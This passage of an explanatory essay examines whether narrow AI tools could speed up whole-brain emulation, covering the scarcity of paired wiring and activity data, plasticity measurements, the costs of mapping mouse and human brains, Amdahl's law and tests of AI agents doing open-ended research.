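CASP also had the advantage of scoring what biologists wanted, an accurate structure. A forecast of a worm's next thirty seconds would be wanted mainly as evidence that a model can be trusted in situations no one has tested, and a high score on one test is weak evidence of that. Separate tests of activity, memory and behaviour would also be easy to beat without emulating a brain. A statistical forecaster could win on activity, an image classifier on memory, and a controller trained by imitation on behaviour.

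The organisers could prevent this by requiring each team to enter the same program in every test, unchanged. A program could still pass them all for the wrong reasons, but that would be much harder to do by accident than making a simulated fly walk, because the same wrong mechanisms would have to produce the right activity, response to interference and memories.

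## Where would the training data come from?

AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, an archive that took half a century to build. *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research* reports that the archive now holds more than 250,000 structures from about 60,000 depositors. *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* (Iwasa, Goodsell and colleagues, 2025) estimates that replacing its contents would cost more than $23 billion, or about $100,000 for each of the 230,000 structures it held at the time.

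When the Protein Data Bank held nearly 90,000 structures, *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* roughly estimated that redoing them all might cost $1–10 billion, at about $70,000 each. Laboratories had determined the structures one at a time for their own research, and journals required them to deposit the results, so nobody had to raise that money all at once.

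The archive is also uniform. *Analysis of impact metrics for the Protein Data Bank* describes how the archive's centres in the United States, Europe and Japan share one data dictionary and one system for checking new entries. A program can therefore read every entry in the same way.

The same money would map far fewer brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a zebrafish larva's brain has about 100,000 neurons. At the recent zebrafish price of roughly $100 per neuron, mapping one brain costs about $10 million. So $23 billion would map about 2,300 brains, about 1% of the number of structures in the Bank. This doesn't include the cost of recording any neural activity.

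### How much paired data exists

To learn how wiring produces activity, a model needs data on both from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired data "exceptionally rare". This table follows their 2025 review and adds the newer zebrafish draft. It leaves out datasets from smaller pieces of tissue, and other paired datasets may have appeared since.

| Animal | Wiring | Activity | Both from the same animal |
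|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About ten connectomes | About half the neurons, in hundreds of worms | None |
| Larval zebrafish | A draft whole-brain map | Most of the brain, about once a second | One fish, with two hours of recording |
| Fruit fly | Several complete maps | Most of the brain, but without resolving every cell | None |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of about 500 | Up to a million neurons in the cortex | One cubic millimetre from one mouse |
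| Human | One cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | Small groups of cells, in patients | None |

The mouse dataset came from the MICrONS consortium, which recorded about 75,000 neurons in 14 sessions of 80 minutes each over six days before cutting the tissue. Building the dataset took five years.

For the worm, modellers combine a wiring map from one animal with recordings from others. This is easier than in most species because every worm has the same named neurons. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so when a model fails to match a recording, the modeller can't tell whether the equations are wrong or the recorded worm was wired differently.

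Even paired recordings miss most of the brain's chemistry. In zebrafish, researchers have working sensors for glutamate, GABA, acetylcholine, dopamine, noradrenaline and ATP, but the fish's brain also contains more than 100 neuropeptides. The sensors are proteins, so protein-design software might help make the missing ones. That would be a fairly direct way for AlphaFold's successors to contribute to emulation.

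### Why a million neurons are not a million examples

The fly brain has 139,000 neurons, more than half the number of structures in the Protein Data Bank, but they are less independent as training examples because they all come from one animal. They share a genome, an age and a life history, and were imaged with the same microscope. If the animal was ill or the chemical fixation went slightly wrong, all of them may be unusual in the same way.

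Statisticians have a standard formula for how much such a sample is worth when estimating an average:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of neurons and ρ is the average correlation between neurons from the same brain. If ρ is only 0.01 (an invented figure), 139,000 neurons are worth about 100 independent ones. Imaging another 139,000 from the same animal would add almost nothing, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Imaging 139,000 neurons in each of ten brains would give the equivalent of about 1,000 independent neurons.

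Whether one brain provides enough training data depends on what the model has to learn. One brain may contain plenty of examples of how a neuron's shape affects its electrical behaviour, because its neurons have many shapes. But for learning how individuals differ, it counts as only one example, however many neurons it has.

The Protein Data Bank has a milder form of the problem. It contains near-duplicates, but its entries still cover a great variety of folds, whereas the table above covers one fish and a small piece of one mouse.

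Combining data from several animals has had mixed results. Pooling recordings from eight mice greatly improved the model of visual cortex described earlier, but training the zebrafish forecasting model first on data from two other fish didn't help. Zanichelli and colleagues think one failure on a new benchmark is weak evidence about whether the approach can work.

The best estimate of how much data might be enough comes from a study of worms. In work that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained networks to forecast neural activity. The forecasts stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. With the type of network that gained most from extra data, each doubling of the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, forecasting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from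 roughly 8,400 worms.

That is about 30 times the existing data, or nearly five more doublings, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing far beyond the tested range. Still, recording 8,400 worms is manageable. If each recording lasted 16 minutes, as in one of the larger existing datasets, the set would take about 2,240 hours of microscope time. Ten microscopes running eight hours a day could finish in a month. No other animal in the table could provide thousands of independent examples so easily, though these recordings would not have matching maps.

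### Can AI make up for missing standards?

Recordings from different laboratories often aren't comparable. The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together* (2026) argues that AI cannot fix this after the data have been collected. The essay credits AlphaFold's success to decades of standardised reporting by crystallographers, and it gives a similar explanation for the first large brain models. One of its examples is TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026 to predict brain scans of people watching, listening and reading. TRIBE v2 was trained on more than 1,000 hours of scans of about 720 people. Researchers could combine these scans largely because they had already agreed on how to store them.

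The essay's most telling example is a small voltage that arises where the fluid in a recording electrode meets the fluid around the cell. If the experimenter doesn't correct for it, every reading is off by 10 to 15 millivolts. Some laboratories correct for it and others don't, and their papers often omit this detail. One laboratory might report that a cell fires at −50 millivolts and another that the same cell fires at −62.

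In the whole-brain fly model described earlier, one synapse changes a neuron's voltage by 0.275 millivolts, so an error of 12 millivolts would equal the effect of about 44 synapses firing together. According to the essay, there are dozens of other such details, including temperature, electrode type and filter settings.

The essay also cites work by Shreejoy Tripathy and colleagues, who collected the recording conditions from thousands of published reports and modelled their effects. With those effects modelled, the team's accuracy in sorting new recordings into known types of neuron rose from 48% to 81%. According to the essay, most of the seemingly random variation between cells came from differences in method.

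The author has a stake in this argument. He discloses that he founded Senscience, which developed a data-management platform and the data standard that the essay offers as part of the solution. He also advises a brain-data archive that the essay mentions approvingly. But readers don't have to take his word for the voltage error, which electrophysiologists have known about for decades.

Many AI researchers take the opposite view. Language models learned from the open web, which follows no standard at all, so a large enough brain model might likewise learn to separate the biology from the quirks of each laboratory. A more careful version of this idea gives the network a description of how each recording was made. The essay accepts that such methods already work for some data on gene activity in single cells, but says that they need three things:

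- Descriptions detailed enough to cover whatever differs between recordings. A network can't correct for temperature if nobody wrote it down.
- Overlap between conditions. Some laboratories have to record the same kind of cell in different ways, so that the network can see what the method changes.
- Biology that doesn't vary in step with the method. If one laboratory records only young mice at room temperature and another only old mice at body temperature, no amount of data from the two will separate the effect of age from the effect of heat.

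The worm study shows both the promise of pooling and its cost. Simeon and colleagues combined recordings from several laboratories by rescaling each neuron's activity:

z = (x − mean)/standard deviation

A neuron whose brightness varies between 10 and 20 can look identical, after this rescaling, to one that varies between 100 and 200. That is useful if the difference came from the microscopes, but if the first neuron really was less active, the rescaling has removed information that an emulation would need.

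Tripathy's result arguably supports both sides. It shows how much damage unrecorded methods do, but also that a fairly simple model can undo much of it when the conditions can be recovered from the papers. Neuroscientists can't go as far as weather forecasters did with ERA5, though, because they have no equivalent physical model of the brain.

New data is easier to standardise because laboratories can agree on the method in advance. The International Brain Laboratory had 11 laboratories train mice on the same decision-making task and record from them with the same type of probe, which gave comparable data from 115 animals and 267 brain areas. Advocates of scaling also want standardised data. According to the essay on the "bitter lesson" in The Transmitter, too much existing data sits on laboratories' own hard drives.

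### The missing data on learning

Researchers have even less data on plasticity than on activity. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no substantive plasticity dataset exists for the zebrafish, even though it is one of the easiest animals to record from. A useful record would give a neuron's type, its state and the inputs it received, and then how its synapses had changed after a certain time:

Δw = f(type, state, inputs, T)

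Δw is the change in a synapse's strength, T is the elapsed time, and f is the rule a model would have to learn.

Experimenters have found simple versions of f. In one well-known rule, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one:

Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the gap between the two spikes. If A is 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by about 0.6%. If the receiving neuron fires first, the synapse weakens instead.

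The rule describes what happens under particular laboratory conditions, and it has no term for the molecules that make a change last. For a zebrafish larva to get used to a repeated startling stimulus over the long term, its cells have to make new proteins. A model based only on spike timing can't predict what happens if the cells don't make those proteins.

This gap is hard to fill. Scanning kills the animal, so researchers can map a brain's synapses before or after it has learned something, but not both. They have to compare different animals instead. They can watch neurons in a dish for longer, but those neurons aren't part of an animal that sleeps, eats and gets frightened.

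Doing such experiments in bulk would cost about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million, according to an informal estimate from 2026. Automated equipment would grow neurons from stem cells in small wells, stimulate each neuron in a chosen way, fix it chemically after a set time, and read out its molecules with a microscope.

The first figure is consistent with the prices it is based on. At $30–100 per measurement, materials and running costs for a million measurements come to $30–100 million. If each measurement takes half an hour of microscope time, one microscope can do about 17,000 a year. Finishing within a year would therefore take about 60 microscopes, at $200,000–500,000 each. Five automated culture systems at $1–5 million each bring the total to $47–155 million.

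At the same prices, a hundred million measurements would cost $4.7–15.5 billion. The upper limit of $10 billion therefore depends on bulk buying making the materials much cheaper, which is plausible but unproven.

The number of measurements researchers would need is much less certain than the price of each. Suppose they want to cover 100 types of neuron, each in 20 states, with 50 patterns of input and 10 lengths of time. Measuring each combination just once would take a million measurements. If the effect of an input also depends on what the neighbouring cells are doing, a hundred million may not be enough.

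The measurements also wouldn't show a single cell changing, because reading out a cell's molecules destroys it. A model would have to learn from differences between groups of cells, as models of gene activity do. In principle, a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a synapse could show the whole change, but these simulations are still much too slow to cover the hours over which memories form.

### General rules and individual brains

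A narrow AI could be most like AlphaFold when it learns features of the brain that vary little between animals. The rules for how synapses change and the properties of a given ion channel are probably much the same in every healthy mouse, and the relationship between a neuron's shape and its firing threshold may be too. Researchers could work these out from many animals, train a model on them once, and use it on every brain they scan afterwards.

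No such model could supply an individual's wiring. Flies with the same genes can have different preferences for turning left or right that last for days, and no model trained on other flies could predict which way a particular fly prefers to turn.

A plain list of the connections in a human brain would fill roughly 1.2 to 2.3 petabytes, over a million times the size of the genome. This estimate assumes 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per neuron and about 36 bits per synapse, enough to specify which of the brain's 86 billion neurons it connects to. Much of the list may follow patterns that a model could learn, but the rest comes from chance and experience, including the person's memories, and researchers have to measure it in the brain itself.

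The rules may also be less general than this suggests. People carry different versions of the genes for ion channels and receptors, so a model might need a person's genome as an extra input. Rules learned in one species may not hold in another. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure nearly everything, and then apply what they learn to mammals. But some worm neurons mostly use smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, and worms rely unusually heavily on chemical signals that bypass synapses. Fish are a safer guide to mice, since both are vertebrates with spiking neurons.

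### Who would collect it?

Few people could currently produce the training data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A university laboratory also has little reason to spend years producing standard data for others to use, because its students need papers and its grants run out.

Zanichelli and colleagues suggest focused research organisations for some of this work. These non-profits employ scientists and engineers full-time to build one tool or dataset over a fixed period, then close or find other funding. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose one to map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose the animals for their contrasting social behaviour and hope that comparing the brains' reward circuits will help people design safer AI.

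The organisation would cost the US government $150 million over five years, about $50 million for equipment and $100 million for running costs. It would release a pilot volume of ten cubic millimetres in the first year and a complete male mouse connectome, labelled with cell types and the main neurotransmitters, by the end of the second. Congress would pay through the National Science Foundation. Congress guaranteed the National Institutes of Health several years of money for the BRAIN Initiative, a national neuroscience programme that began in 2013, but didn't do the same for the other agencies involved.

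This isn't much money by the standards of biology. Biohub and its partners have announced twelve times as much for data on cells. But the budget allows only $30 million per brain, far below the few hundred million dollars that Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost. Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who proposed the plan, expect the lower price "in the near future". Both have a stake in the plan. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up organisations of this kind, and Payne runs E11 Bio, which is developing the barcoding method that the project would use.

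The project would do little to fill the last column of the table, because its milestones include no recordings of activity. It would also include only one brain from each species. If the vole's reward circuit differs from the mouse's, researchers won't know whether the two species differ or only these two animals do. Brains from several mice and several voles would answer that question better than one brain from each of five species.

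Starting with the worm would be cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest mapping 100 worms to find out how much their wiring varies. In 2023, Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically switching neurons on and off to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments and, as of the 2025 review, hadn't published a budget.

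Someone would also have to maintain the data. *Structural biology data archiving* cites an estimate that archiving a protein structure forever costs about 1% of what it cost to determine. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* gives the Protein Data Bank's budget as about $5 million a year. Brain data would cost more to store, since a mouse brain imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres takes up about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) before compression. Finding a long-term funder may be harder than covering the cost of storage. The US government has supported the Protein Data Bank continuously since 1971, according to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*, whereas the organisation that Marblestone and Payne propose would shut down after five years.

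## How much would a set of narrow tools shorten the whole project?

Making one stage of a project faster helps only as much as that stage contributed to the total. Computer engineers have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If a tool makes a share p of a project's work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s). For example, if tracing takes half of a project's time and a tool makes it ten times faster, S = 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even an infinitely fast tool would only double the project's speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. The formula also works for costs.

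### A mouse brain with free proofreading

Schons cites a Wellcome estimate for a mouse brain of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, or $7.2–21.3 billion in total. If an AI tool did all the proofreading for free, only the imaging cost would remain, making the map 36 to 71 times cheaper.

That range leaves out some of the computing. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts the same estimate and adds $400 million a year for two years to align and segment the images. With that included, the map would cost $1.1 billion even if proofreading were free, which is only 7 to 20 times less. Proofreading also isn't free yet. If PATHFINDER, Google's tracing system, really cuts proofreading work 84-fold, Wellcome's original budget would shrink by a factor of 25 to 39.

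Narrow tools would shorten the project much less than they would reduce its cost. Wellcome expected the map to take up to 17 years, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five of them. If imaging still takes five years, instant proofreading would make the project at most 17/5 = 3.4 times faster. If computers then need two more years to align and segment the images, the limit is 17/7, or about 2.4 times. Researchers could also halve the imaging time without AI, by buying 20 more microscopes.

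Payne predicts that the cost will fall 100-fold within five years, and proofreading alone can't account for that. He also expects light microscopes and expanded tissue to make imaging ten times cheaper, and more efficient software to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper. Together these would reduce the remaining $1.1 billion to somewhere between $38 million and $110 million. Schons likewise credits three advances for his belief that a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million: expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. Only PATHFINDER is mainly an AI tool. (Elsewhere in the same essay he expects the first map to cost a few hundred million.)

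These costs cover only a wiring map. In a project that also records activity, proofreading is a smaller share of the cost. Schons says the zebrafish project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and its proofreading needs about 35 person-years. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, that is $3.5 million, or at most about a third of the total. Free proofreading would therefore reduce the cost of such a project by a factor of about 1.5 at most.

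Recording is also the stage furthest from working in a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The largest optical recordings sample about a million cells 20 times a second. By Schons's figures, recording a whole mouse brain would take 700 times as much data per second, and a human brain 860,000 times as much. Researchers therefore couldn't finish the project for mammals without a model that replaces most of the recording by inferring what neurons do from their structure.

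### The physical work of scanning a human brain

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) scales up Wellcome's figures by volume and estimates that a human wiring map would cost $20–59 trillion. The upper end is about two years of US economic output. Imaging alone would cost roughly $550–830 billion when scaled up by the same factor, so a human map made with electron microscopes would be unaffordable even if proofreading were free.

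Expansion microscopy might. An informal estimate from 2026 works through what it would involve. The estimate is one author's, made with the help of an AI model that wrote most of the appendices containing the detailed figures. Technicians would cut the preserved brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and put each of them through the same steps:

- about 12 hours for a gel to set inside the tissue
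- 4 hours in chemicals that loosen the proteins, then 2 hours of swelling in water
- another 12 hours for a second gel and a second expansion
- 4 hours for each round of antibody staining
- imaging under a light microscope

The author assumes that engineers can combine the sample preparation used in LICONN with the speed of a much faster microscope, which doesn't yet have the resolution for this job. Imaging would then take about 16,000 microscope-years. To finish in one year, the project would need 16,000 microscopes, with parts costing $0.8–1.6 billion in total, and 1,000 to 2,000 full-time staff to process the tissue. Manufacturers make a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind each year. Finishing in three months would take about four times as many microscopes and workers. The chemistry would take several weeks however many people worked on it.

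These figures are rough. One table lists an imaging time of 6.5 hours per block, but 16,000 microscope-years for 1.2 million blocks works out at almost five days each.

An older estimate is far higher. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, proposed a plan for uploading people at the 2023 workshop in Oxfordshire, and later that year discussed it online with Anders Sandberg and others in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. He calculated the number of microscopes like this:

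1. The human brain and spinal cord take up about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding the tissue 11 times in each direction makes that 1.9 cubic metres.
2. A light-sheet microscope covers about 10^−14 cubic metres a second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10^14 seconds of microscope time.
3. Ten years is about 3 × 10^8 seconds, so finishing in ten years takes some 600,000 microscopes.
4. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion, before research and running costs.

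That is six million microscope-years, nearly 400 times the 2026 figure. Almost all of the difference comes from different assumptions about how fast a microscope can work.

Davidad also considered a cheaper method, using intense X-rays from a particle accelerator called a synchrotron. He estimated that 300 X-ray beamlines could scan a human brain in ten years for about $3 billion, if engineers made them ten times faster. However, X-rays show the shapes of cells but can distinguish very few kinds of protein. Davidad thinks an emulation requires data on how densely each kind of receptor and channel is packed into a neuron's membrane, and he gave about 70% odds that these proteins would be an obstacle.

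A narrow model could save the most money by predicting a neuron's proteins from its shape and location. Researchers would train it on samples from every brain area, imaged with protein labels. If it worked, they could scan the rest of the brain with X-rays and save about $117 billion, based on davidad's figures. The model would replace a measurement, as AlphaFold does. Nobody knows whether a neuron's shape contains enough information to predict its proteins, and davidad points out that researchers can't find out without first developing the protein labels.

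### What AI can speed up

In the same discussion, davidad ranked the parts of the project by how soon AI could accelerate them, starting with the easiest.

1. Image analysis. He considered this already under way, since deep learning had been speeding up the tracing of neurons since 2017.
2. Modelling a nervous system's dynamics from its map. He called this a mathematical problem that needs more structure than ordinary deep learning offers, but "not that far off".
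3. Smarter microscopy, in which software steers the beam or lens to get more information from fewer electrons or photons.
4. Engineering the microscopes, and the machines that slice and prepare the tissue.
5. Planning the manufacture of all this equipment cheaply, and managing its breakdowns and repairs. He thought this would take abilities close to those of a superintelligence that could run a fleet of robots without human help.

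The evidence since 2023 supports the first item better than the second. Tracing has kept improving, but the worm's wiring turned out to predict its neural signals poorly. That test isn't quite fair to davidad's plan, which would also measure the membrane proteins. But even at the time, Niccolò Zanichelli doubted that static maps or recordings from brain implants would yield a faithful copy of a human brain, though he told the workshop that machine learning had revolutionised connectomics.

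The third item matters because it would reduce the imaging time that the mouse calculation treated as fixed. Suppose a microscope scans everything quickly at first and returns only to places where the software's tracing is uncertain. If, to use invented numbers, 10% of the tissue needs the usual slow scan and the rest can go ten times faster, imaging speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10), or about 5.3, which would cut five years of imaging to about one.

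Schons doubts that gains like these will multiply across the whole project. The stages depend on one another and each can fail, chemical steps can't be rushed, and people need years of practice to handle brain tissue well. He guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates ten years later for the mouse and 20 to 50 years later for a human. These estimates assume that equipment will get cheaper, since he puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion at current prices.

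### Working out what is missing

Sandberg worried less about the speed of any one stage than about what happens when a finished model disagrees with the animal. Researchers would first check the simulator for mistakes, then the scan, then the original experiment. AI assistants could do many of these checks at once. If everything passes, something must be missing from the model, perhaps a signal that nobody measured, and someone has to guess what it is. Sandberg thought that guessing well would take a deep understanding of the field, and that AI agents short of general intelligence had not yet shown they could help with it.

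He feared that a project without that understanding would get stuck in "endless parameter-fiddling", in which a good fit hides what the model leaves out. The team would have enormous amounts of data and several explanations that fit it, but wouldn't know which experiment to do next.

Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation raised two related problems at the workshop, according to the Foresight Institute's summary of his talk. One is that errors accumulate. For example, tracing software might fuse two neurons into one. A second model, which identifies cell types by their shape, would then misclassify the hybrid, and a third would give it the wrong firing threshold. The fitting software would compensate by strengthening a few nearby synapses until the simulated circuit's activity matched the recording. Each tool may have done well in its own tests, where people had cleaned up the inputs.

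The other problem Koene raises is the number of combinations. A circuit with 100 unknown numbers, each with ten possible values, has 10^100 possible settings. If researchers can divide it into ten pieces with ten unknowns each, and record the signals that pass between them, they can fit each piece separately, which leaves only 10 × 10^10 settings. Gradient descent avoids trying every setting, but it may settle on the wrong one, as with the two-neuron circuit. Koene therefore wants to begin with simulated circuits, as his foundation's contest does, and to prioritize validation data over collecting more data.

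Amdahl's law doesn't cover any of this, because it assumes that the amount of work stays the same. A project that learns from its failures takes

total time = number of rounds × time per round

Suppose a team needs four rounds of 17 months each, or 68 months in total. Narrow tools cut each round to five months, which would bring the total down to 20. But if the team keeps adjusting the wrong part of the model and needs 12 rounds, the project takes 60 months, only eight fewer than without the tools.

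Faster rounds can also help a team discover what it is missing. One participant in the discussion argued that if researchers face that question a few times a week, automating everything else might let them face it a few times a day. That pace is realistic for software, but a round that involves a living brain takes much longer. Even two months is optimistic, according to the 2026 estimate.

Davidad suggested shortening the rounds with organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown from stem cells. Researchers could record the activity of every cell in an organoid, scan it, and test whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recording. But unlike a worm, an organoid has no behaviour or learned memories to check the model against. It might also lack the signals it would get from other parts of a brain.

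### The optimistic case

Robert McIntyre, who spoke of uploading a human within five years, told the workshop that scanning a brain down to every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. He would practise on simpler brains first. He suggested handling learning and other slow changes with transformers that have an unlimited context window, which could take into account the emulation's entire history.

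McIntyre's price is less than a thousandth of what davidad's microscopes would cost. But davidad thought McIntyre had helped come up with the original estimate of about $100 billion for those microscopes, so the lower price may assume a different method, possibly X-rays. Logan Collins told the same workshop that a single purpose-built beamline could image a human brain in about a year. Davidad estimated that the same job would take about 3,000 beamline-years, partly because he wanted finer detail.

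McIntyre's best idea may be a fully differentiable pipeline, in which researchers would train all the software together, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2. The tracing software would then learn to avoid the mistakes that do the most harm in later steps, which would help with the accumulating errors Koene describes.

But that kind of training needs far more paired data than one zebrafish and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex can provide. It also can't correct the physical stages. If the stain didn't show a receptor, the software can only adjust its other numbers to compensate, which is the failure Sandberg described.

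### Does joining the tools take a general AI?

When everything works, connecting the tools takes hardly any intelligence. An ordinary script can send a traced neuron to a model that identifies its type, then pass the result to a simulator. People step in when the simulation doesn't match the animal, and they also choose the experiments and build the equipment. A project could keep people in those roles and use only narrow AI, but their work would then be part of 1 − p, the fraction of the work in Amdahl's law that the tools don't speed up.

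General AI already does part of the work of building narrow models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system called ERA. Researchers give it a task, some data and a way to calculate a score. A language model writes a program, and ERA runs it in a sealed-off environment and scores it. ERA then picks one of the programs written so far, prompts the language model to improve it, and repeats. Scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

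To decide which program to work on next, ERA calculates a priority for each:

priority = rank score + (1/n) × √N/(1 + v)

Programs that did better have a higher rank score. In the formula, n is the number of programs so far, v is the number of times ERA has visited a given program or its descendants, and N is the total number of visits. With 100 programs and 400 visits, a program with a rank score of 0.93 and 19 visits gets 0.93 + 0.01 × 20/20 = 0.94. One with a rank score of 0.90 and a single visit gets 0.90 + 0.01 × 20/2 = 1.00, so ERA tries that one next. This keeps the search from spending all its time on a program that did well early.

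ERA produced 40 programs that beat every published method on a public leaderboard for combining single-cell data from different laboratories. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with recordings that don't follow a common standard. The best program scored 14% higher than the best published method, partly because it joined two existing methods. On ZAPBench, which tests forecasts of a zebrafish's brain activity, Aygün and colleagues describe ERA's performance as expert-level. They say such a system can cut the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days.

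General AI can speed up the modelling stage a great deal, provided that a computer can calculate the score. Aygün and colleagues distinguish between improving a predictive model and making a genuine discovery, which requires reasoning about causes. The AI-written model of the simulated zebrafish shows why this matters, because it relied on connections that the fish didn't have. A system like ERA would adjust parameters much faster than any person could, so if the score rewarded the wrong thing, it would also reach the wrong answer faster.

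The remaining jobs have no score to calculate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on such work. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

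The agents did all the engineering without help, but made little progress on the research questions. One paper got 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed directions similar to the human researchers', then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviewers warned them about many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

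A brain emulation project needs someone who can recognise that an approach has failed and think of a different one, and the agents were bad at both. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only two papers, both in machine learning rather than neuroscience, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A rerun of one question with an OpenAI model gave similar results. More capable models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

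### Where narrow AI ends

A program that forecasts a zebrafish's brain activity is as narrow as AlphaFold, even if a general language model wrote it. ERA is harder to classify. Its language model can write about almost anything, but here it can only rewrite programs to raise a score that people chose. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran on a similar kind of model but had far more freedom, because they planned their own experiments, managed a budget and used the web. Whether a system counts as narrow now depends on how people set it up as well as what its model can do.

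This complicates the safety case for narrow tools. If general models are the quickest way to build such tools, emulation speeds up as general AI improves, which makes it harder for emulation to get ahead of general AI. The slowest parts of the project make this worse. Davidad thought automating the manufacturing would take something close to superintelligence, and Sandberg thought noticing what is missing would take at least human-level intelligence. An AI that could do either would be much like the one the workshop's participants hoped to have emulations ready for.

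According to the 2026 estimate, general AI will probably come first. Even if a superintelligent AI appeared tomorrow and did all the thinking, the estimated wait for a human emulation would be about six months if everything went right the first time, and more likely over a year. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and the method would have to work on a mouse before anyone tried it on a person.
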